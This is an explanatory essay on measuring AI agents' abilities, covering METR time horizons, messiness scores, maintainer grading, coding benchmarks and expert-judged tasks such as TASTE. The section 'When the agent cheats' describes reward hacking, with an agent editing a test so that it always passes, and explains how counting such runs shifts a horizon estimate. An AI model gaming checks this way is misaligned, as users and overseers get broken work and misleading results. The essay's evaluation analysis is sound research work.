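In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among recent models for which it had not published a horizon, although it says it skips some models because it has limited capacity.

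METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of what evaluators do instead. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. (NanoGPT speedruns are contests to train a small language model as fast as possible.) The judgment may well be right, but one task and a company's own account are weaker evidence than results from a suite of 228 tasks.

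The obvious solution is to write longer tasks and time people on them, but this quickly requires a lot of human time. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. For a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours, four attempts would take 668 hours. Four such tasks would take more human time than all the timed attempts in the original study. Many of the attempts would probably also fail, since only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two groups of longer tasks in that study.

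### When the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent asked to fix the broken export button, for example, might edit the test so that it always passes. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Other treatments, such as discarding the runs, can give a figure in between.

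The formula helps explain how the range can be so wide. An agent with a β of 0.6 might solve 40% of 16-hour tasks honestly and pass another 30% by cheating. Its horizon is about 10 hours if the cheating runs count as failures and about 43 hours if they count as successes. The difference grows if cheating is most common on the longest tasks, because the curve that counts cheating as success then barely falls.

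At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 11 to 270 hours would take over 16 months. A single decision about scoring can therefore change the estimated time horizon more than several generations of models do.

None of the options is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the agent's ability if it might have been able to do the task honestly. Throwing out the run assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they can and can't do, which seems unlikely. For someone who wants to know how much work an AI company can hand to the model, the lowest figure is probably the best guide, because an employee who asked for a working export button isn't helped by an agent that edits the test instead. The 270-hour figure is also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusted its suite in May.

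### Whose hours?

METR's human times come from people who have never seen the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the codebase would often be much faster.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to make a small set of real changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an agent with a four-hour horizon would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a maintainer about 13 to 48 minutes.

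This is a large correction for AI companies, where most staff know their own systems well. It may also explain part of a disagreement about the chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies, and found the METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. But if the companies measured task lengths in employees' hours, employees' familiarity with their own systems could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. Naam's horizons for these models are also extrapolations from a capability index, not METR measurements.

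Even as a measure of contractors' time, the task lengths are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

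Failed human attempts are another source of error. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a person who works for ten hours and gives up doesn't affect the task's length, even though a task that people fail is presumably harder than those times suggest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues had also argued.

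The slope does change if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check whether it gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would take an average professional longer than METR recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. An uneven error also seems to have affected the results when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench checked by human reviewers. The reviewers had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who knew the codebase a little, and they underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest fixes. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

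### Does each doubling mean the same amount of progress?

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which can rise at different rates but never falls, and fitted its shape to the data. All the models share the same curve, so it converts the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI.

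The curve is close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in the suite was barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their versions of the formula also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

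Today's leading models are well past this range, so the finding doesn't directly affect their horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But the flat stretch could be peculiar to METR's tasks, and with so few long tasks, nobody can rule out a similar stretch between, say, 20 and 200 hours. If one exists, a modest improvement in a model could move its horizon from one end of the stretch to the other. They recommend publishing the conversion curve along with the horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

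The suite also covers only a narrow part of intellectual work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within the suite, agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

### Splitting long work among many agents

METR excludes work that people could easily split up, because many short jobs don't add up to one long task. The typical long task in the suite is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous ones can understand.

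This rule works well for tasks of a few hours but is harder to apply to tasks of months or years, because almost any project that long has parts that different people could work on at the same time. Cotra doubts that the time horizon keeps its meaning once work can be split among many agents. If one agent can plan a year-long project, hand out a few hundred day-long pieces and put the results together, no agent has to do more than a few days of connected work. The system's horizon might jump to years on projects that split cleanly, but stay at a few days on a chain of experiments that each depend on the last. An average over both kinds would mostly reflect how many of each the evaluator had included.

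The proposed alternative is to rate a task by team time, which is how long it would take a team instead of one person. Suppose a company has to update 1,000 independent programs, and each takes one working day. One person would need about four years, but a team of 100 could finish in two weeks. Now suppose a researcher has to run 100 two-week experiments and must see each result before designing the next. One person would again need about four years, and extra staff would hardly help. The two projects get the same rating in single-person time, but in team time the first is rated at two weeks and the second at nearly four years.

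The time a task takes a team would be a better measure for agents, since a company can start 100 copies of an agent as easily as one. But that time depends on the team's size and how well it is managed, so evaluators would have to standardize both. Human timings are already expensive, and using teams would make them more so. One attempt by ten people over two weeks would take about 800 hours of work, nearly a third of what METR needed for its entire original suite.

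## Rating messiness and grading whole pieces of work

A time horizon treats two eight-hour tasks as equally long, even if one comes with a test suite and the other with a vague request from a manager. To try to measure this difference, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that real work often has and benchmarks usually lack, and rated the longer tasks in METR's 2025 suite on each. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has, from 0 to 16.

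### The 16 factors

METR doesn't group the factors, but they fall roughly into six kinds. Some of the examples below are METR's and the rest are illustrations.

| Kind | Factor | Example of a task that gets the point |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and grading | Scoring is not purely automatic | A person has to judge the finished report |
| | Unstated requirements | The agent has to train a good small model, and one that takes a minute per token would be useless |
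| | Scoring not fully explained | The agent has to balance speed against accuracy without knowing how much each counts |
| | No supplied way to check the answer | The agent has no test suite or score to consult along the way |
| Mistakes and resources | Limited resource | The agent gets only ten guesses |
| | Hard to reset | The agent can't get back to the starting point unless it planned for this |
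| | Irreversible mistakes | An early error permanently lowers the best possible score |
| Setting | Changing environment | Traffic to a website rises while the agent repairs it |
| | Unclear cause and effect | A computing system slows down at random, so the agent can't tell whether its own change was to blame |
| | Exploited weaknesses | An opposing program attacks the agent's code |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent has to manage several training runs at once |
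| Missing knowledge | Information seeking | The agent has to probe an unfamiliar system |
| | Novel situation | The agent has to build a language model without using division |
| The agent itself | Self-modification | The agent has to write a new tool for itself |
| | Self-improvement | The agent has to create training data that makes it better at many kinds of task |
| Realism | Real-life source | The task is a real bug that nobody has simplified |

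Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Irreversible mistakes count only if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. Unstated requirements count only if the scoring covers them.

### Rating two tasks

The broken export button gets one point, because it is a real problem. A generous rater might add a second for information seeking, since the agent has to read unfamiliar code. Nothing else applies. The failing test lets the agent check its work, and the agent can undo any change.

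The two-week experiment gets all four points for goals and grading. Colleagues have to judge the result, nobody has explained how they will weigh it, no answer key exists, and a fix that raised the model's score but made it too slow to use would be unwelcome. It gets all three points for mistakes and resources because computing time is limited, can't be recovered once used, and could easily be wasted by a weak researcher on the wrong experiment. It gets two points for its setting because colleagues keep changing the shared code and training runs vary by chance, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference. It also gets one point for information seeking and one for realism, for a total of 11.

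The experiment scores between 11 and 13 because two factors are debatable. METR counts managing several training runs in parallel as real-time coordination, but not monitoring a single run. Whether the situation is novel depends on what went wrong with the model.

The tasks METR rated averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

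### Messier tasks went worse than their length predicts

Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison of success rates would mix the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore used the time-horizon curve to predict each task's success rate from its length, and subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. They then fitted a straight line relating this difference to the messiness score.

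The fitted line had a slope of −0.081, so each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. If agents succeed at 60% of attempts on a four-hour task with a messiness score of 2, the line predicts about 28% on a four-hour task with a score of 6. The fit was loose, with messiness accounting for about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

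The records of the agents' runs suggest some reasons. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, agents had to guess a hidden function with as few probes as possible, and they often couldn't tell whether their answer was right. Agents also tended not to look for information before they needed it. In one task they had instructions for a piece of software, but they typically guessed the commands and read the instructions only after an error.

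Extra mess doesn't always hurt agents, though. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of reports, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the question. People now needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the report was called the "ARA report". Often o1 searched for the exact name in the question, found nothing, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the file more often. This is only one task, but it shows that changes that make a task harder for people don't always make it harder for agents.

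Kwa and colleagues also split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier group and compared agents' progress on each. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents still did worse on the messier tasks, but there was no sign that progress on them was much slower or had stopped.

This is reassuring for anyone who extrapolates the time-horizon trend, but only for tasks about as messy as those in the suite. The suite's "messier" tasks score at most 8, while the two-week experiment scores at least 11. The straight line clearly can't continue that far. A research paper would be 6 to 12 points messier than the average task, so if agents succeeded at half of the tasks of average messiness and the same length, the line would put their success rate on the paper between 3% and minus 46%.

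Some of the factors are also almost absent from the data. A program scored every task in the suite, no task involved working with other autonomous agents, and very few penalized a single mistake. The results therefore can't show how much these features matter, or whether they are worse in combination. An irreversible mistake, for example, is presumably more harmful when the agent gets no sign that it has made one. The 2025 data also can't show whether progress on tasks with messiness scores above 8 is as fast as on the others or much slower.

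### Are the scores too subjective?

The scores depend on opinion. Two contractors and one researcher supplied METR's ratings, and many of the definitions require raters to judge what is "significant" or "likely". Two reasonable people could rate the experiment above two points apart, which would change the success rate predicted by the fitted line by 16 percentage points.

The scores are also unweighted. A task gets two points if it comes from real life and requires the agent to write its own tool. It gets the same score if a single early error ruins the result and the agent can't check its work, even though that combination seems much worse.

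Both complaints have reasonable replies. Random disagreement between raters would normally weaken the measured link between messiness and failure, so it's unlikely to have produced the link. Weighting the factors would be better in principle, but 16 weights would be hard to estimate from about a hundred tasks when some of the factors hardly occur. And the comparison over time needs only a rough division into cleaner and messier tasks.

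METR acknowledges that its researchers chose the messiness factors partly because they seemed to give the models of the time trouble, which probably makes the link between messiness and lower scores look stronger than it should. METR also expected adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis, so it would be a mistake to subtract eight points per factor from the scores of a late-2026 model.

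### A test on METR's own software

Kwa and colleagues also tried agents on work that nobody had designed as a test. They took five recent issues (bug reports and requests) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two because it described separate jobs. They included jobs whether or not a program could check the result. GPT-4o, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each attempted every job at least five times.

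Maintainers, who look after the repository, graded each attempt as a pull request, a proposed change that they review before merging it into the project. Code that they could merge as it stood got 1, and code with small flaws that wouldn't prevent a merge got 0.75. Code that needed minor changes first got 0.25, and code that needed fundamental rework got 0. The table gives the agents' average grades.

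| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (grade) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correction to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (1), on a slight variant | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
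| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

These are the timings behind the finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The last job was among the quickest for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write some simple comments, but the agents never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes at the time, so its failures would be surprising if this were a five-minute task, but not if it were a 93-minute one.

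Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools. The agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. The comparison covered only six jobs and three models from 2024, so we can't conclude much more than that.

METR tried using both contractors and maintainers as graders. Different maintainers' grades had a correlation of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. Maintainers were also faster, taking about 3.5 minutes per attempt compared with eight for contractors. So people who know a project well grade fairly consistently, which is encouraging for AI companies that want to grade agents' work on their own code.

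### Tests and maintainers disagree

Holistic grading means judging a whole piece of work by whether an expert would accept it, and not only by whether it passes automatic tests. In August 2025, METR compared holistic grading with automatic tests on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the maintainers' tests.

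The agent passed those tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests, one per issue, and judged that none was fit to merge. The table shows how often they found each kind of defect.

| Defect | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
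| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was associated with a working main function but had little apparent connection with the other four defects. The percentages in the last column are very rough because only four runs passed.

The finding that none of the pull requests were fit to merge also understates how useful the agent was. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a pull request that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The projects have unusually high standards, and someone writing a script for a single experiment may not care about missing documentation. The agent also had simple tools and only one attempt.

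METR (2026) repeated the comparison in March with actual maintainers and much more data. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

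That 68% directly measures how subjective the decision is. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Poor style was one reason, but some changes broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

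The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. This difference would matter a lot for forecasts, but the evidence for it is weak. Its standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only models that had been the best when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, because human developers can usually revise their work after a review and these agents couldn't. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training.

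Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 issues.

### Results with 2026 models

The newest model in METR's March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The closest equivalent for 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and set out in advance what they would accept. Each task took over 40 hours to prepare.

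The grading combines several methods. Ordinary tests check whether the change works. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how much it may add, and a language model judges style against the maintainer's written criteria. A solution scores zero if it misses any blocker, which is a criterion a maintainer would insist on. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

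One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, so no test of the program's behaviour would catch this. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning would go there, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

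Writing the criteria down in advance lets other people challenge them, though it doesn't make them objective. Cognition requires each task's author to try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and to write a good solution that differs from the official one to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't be trained on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the rubrics.

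In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. By October, Cognition had a harder version with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores alongside those on the previous version, 1.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
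| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Six models that were within eight points of each other on the old version are up to 22 points apart on the new one. It isn't clear how much of the wider spread comes from the stricter criteria, since the reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code. The scores are also not acceptance rates, because an acceptable solution can still lose marks for style. The share of Opus 5.5's solutions that cleared every blocker must therefore be at least 45.5% and is probably higher.

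FrontierCode grades the finished code strictly, but each task comes with a short written description. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that Xinping Lei and colleagues published in November 2026, adds some of the missing factors from METR's list. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SWE-CoWork places agents in a simulated software company with 101 assignments. In each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold different parts of the requirements, some of which conflict. According to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, the colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, so an agent also has to include that context when it asks.

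Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that showed whether a change worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of this gap arises because an agent had to meet every requirement to complete an assignment. If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would meet all six only 6% of the time. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show that the agents were hopeless at dealing with colleagues, but somebody would still have had to finish or correct more than nine in ten of the assignments.

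### What happens to agents' code in real projects

Evaluators could avoid hypothetical decisions by counting how many of an agent's pull requests real projects merge, but projects also leave good code unmerged. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes by five coding agents and found that common reasons for leaving fixes unmerged included failing tests and incomplete solutions, but also workflow and timing.

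*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared fixes by AI agents and people that were meant to make software faster. Projects merged 41% of agents' fixes and 80% of people's. When a reviewer had formally approved the fix, projects merged 95% of agents' fixes and 96% of people's. Without formal approval, they merged 12% of agents' fixes and 61% of people's. This gap could be because agents wrote worse code or because maintainers have more trust in people they know.

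Accepted fixes don't always work, either. When the researchers measured 30 of the merged fixes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence that the fix had worked.

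## Tasks with no answer key

A judgment task is one that has no answer key, so experts score the result. Examples include choosing an experiment, designing a test and weighing an argument. A maintainer who doubts a software fix can run it, but a researcher who doubts a colleague's plan for a two-week experiment has no such check. How useful a model's result on a judgment task is depends on how good the experts' scores are.

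### How experts can score work

Experts may mark a plan more harshly or more generously if they know an AI wrote it. Evaluators can hide the source, but this only partly works. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) hid the source of the arguments they rated, but say it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

A score also means little on its own, because one expert may give a 3 out of 5 to work that another would give a 4. Grading human work alongside the models' work helps by providing a baseline. In METR's study of code changes, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, and without that figure the models would have looked worse than they were.

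The other basic check is whether experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two plans. If both toss coins, they agree half the time, so 50% agreement is no better than chance. Now suppose each expert independently picks the plan that most of the field would prefer with probability *q*. They then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If 80% of experts prefer one of two options, two experts picked at random will agree 68% of the time. An agent that always chose the more popular option would match a randomly picked expert only 80% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to compare an agent's score with the rate at which experts agree than with 100%.

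### METR's evaluation-design task

Alongside new time horizons, METR's November 2026 update included judgment tasks relevant to AI research. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

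Both results can be true, because a design can barely meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to use. If that is what METR meant, the models improved a lot in a year but still produced nothing useful.

A fixed standard can hide gradual improvement. Suppose staff score designs out of 10 and call anything above 7 useful. If designs from three successive generations of models score about 3, 5 and 6.5, the number of useful designs is zero each time, and a fourth generation that scores above 7 appears to have gained the skill suddenly. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* makes the same point about research ideas and experiments that keep falling short of what a researcher would accept. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting the scores as well as the number of useful designs.

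The number of designs also affects how much staff can conclude from finding none useful. If they score 10 designs and find none useful, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If they find none in 100, the upper limit falls to about 3%. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Earlier tests by METR give some idea of what goes wrong. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was only one task, but test designers normally make these choices for the agent.

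### Rating philosophical arguments

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. The arguments probably came from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset by Cooper and colleagues. METR had used LMCA in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1 (METR, 2026), and used it again for Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026).

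Philosophy is relevant to testing AI researchers because some questions in AI research, like those in philosophy, can't be settled by experiment, and people make progress on them by arguing. Cooper and colleagues suggest that experts can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they can't agree on the answer.

One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only states what someone believes. Another critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and the same raters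 gave it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 misjudged the first critique, giving it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters score each critique on several features, such as how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, and then give an overall score. Rating a short example takes 5 to 15 minutes. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the disagreement, and either can add a new rating if they had overlooked something. The original rating stays in the dataset.

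Cooper and colleagues score a model by checking how it orders every pair of critiques of the same position. For each pair in the wrong order, they add the difference between the two human scores. The error for the position is this sum divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people gave three critiques 1.0, 0.3 and 0.05. A model that swaps the bottom two has an error of 0.25/3, or about 0.08, while a model that swaps the top two has an error of 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Smaller penalties for close pairs make sense when ratings are noisy, since the experts themselves might have put two close critiques in either order.

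The main weakness is that one person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The other five raters supplied 512 of the 1,458 ratings. Cooper and colleagues ranked models against Cooper's ratings, so the ranking partly measures how well a model predicts one philosopher's ratings. Human raters who have discussed their disagreements with Cooper may have an advantage that has little to do with better reasoning.

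Models may also have an unfair advantage, because they could do fairly well by recognising the writing style. About half the critiques are model-written, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

### TASTE: choosing between research proposals

LMCA tests whether a model can judge an argument. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), which Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, tests whether a model can judge which of two projects is better. This is closer to a research manager's job.

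The researchers started with 93 research proposals that people had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals. It then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 questions, some worked out this way and some written by the researchers. The experts judged only the model's proposals, so they couldn't simply favour human writing.

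Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every five questions, which comes to about 90 hours of expert time.

The researchers agreed surprisingly little. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

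| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts were no better than a coin toss at predicting each other's preferences. Only strongly confident preferences given after discussion were clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues credit both the discussion and the confidence filter, but the evidence that discussion helped is weak. Agreement among all preferences fell slightly after discussion. Among confident ones it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only about 70 comparisons before and 70 after, that rise could easily be chance.

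Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can resolve these disagreements, but it is less likely to resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

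For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time.

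The formula above gives a *q* of about 0.87 for 77% agreement, so even a perfect judge of what the field prefers would probably score about 87%. The 19 models scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest.

### How much can 92 pairs show?

Each question has two options, so a model that tosses a coin will score 50% on average. It will rarely score exactly 50%, though. The standard error is

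√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052,

or 5.2 percentage points, and 95% of coin-tossing models would score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5's result is at the very edge of this range, and the other 18 models are inside it.

Testing many models makes a lucky score more likely. If all 19 had independently tossed a coin for each pair, the best one would have had about an even chance of matching at least 55 of the 92 labels (60%). The pairs also aren't independent, because they reuse 50 proposals. If they carry only as much information as 50 independent pairs, coin tossing could produce scores from 36% to 64%.

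There is some evidence that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. It rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let the model reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when the model had to rate each proposal separately. But both tests use the same pairs, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

The human result is more certain. Baig and colleagues checked it on 85 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the true figure is probably between 68% and 86%. The experts clearly share some judgment about these pairs, and it's fairly clear that they predict each other's judgments better than Fable 5 does. The test provides almost no evidence about which of the other models is best.

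Models in the test that were newer than Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range expected from chance. This is a bit surprising given how much models had improved at other tasks, but with only 92 pairs, even a ten-point improvement could go unnoticed.

Random guessing could have produced the lowest score, about 41%, so that score isn't evidence of bad judgment either. A much lower score would mean that the model systematically preferred what the researchers disliked. Baig and colleagues found one way this could happen. They had told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but when the two proposals answered the same question, models still focused on this in 42% of their explanations. Hiding the question raised their scores by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by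 as much as 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

To cut the margin of error from ten points to five, evaluators would need about 384 independent pairs. At TASTE's rate of about an hour of expert time per pair, that would take one researcher nearly ten working weeks.

### Are the experts right?

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

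One alternative is to test models' predictions against what happened to real research. *TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gather citations, and tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed. It estimates velocity by fitting a straight line to each paper's citation count over time. This method needs no experts, and citation velocity is a fair sign that others found the work useful. But fashionable topics and famous authors attract citations too, and most of the work inside an AI company never becomes a paper.

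Models can already do useful safety research when they can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly, and also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked on and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So at least in safety research, models seem better at improving a score than at judging which project is worth doing.

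### Open-world evaluations and CRUX

The tasks above end with a rating or a document. Real projects also involve forms, passwords, waiting and other people, and an agent can fail at any of these. In what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation, an agent works in a real setting on one or a few long tasks, each of which would typically take a person days or weeks. People judge the result by closely reading the record of what the agent did. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, which would be impractical across hundreds of benchmark tasks.

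An open-world evaluation is meant to find the most an agent can do with enough money and a little help, whereas a benchmark estimates how often an agent succeeds on average. Kapoor and colleagues want these evaluations mainly as an early warning, because what is expensive and unreliable today may soon be common.

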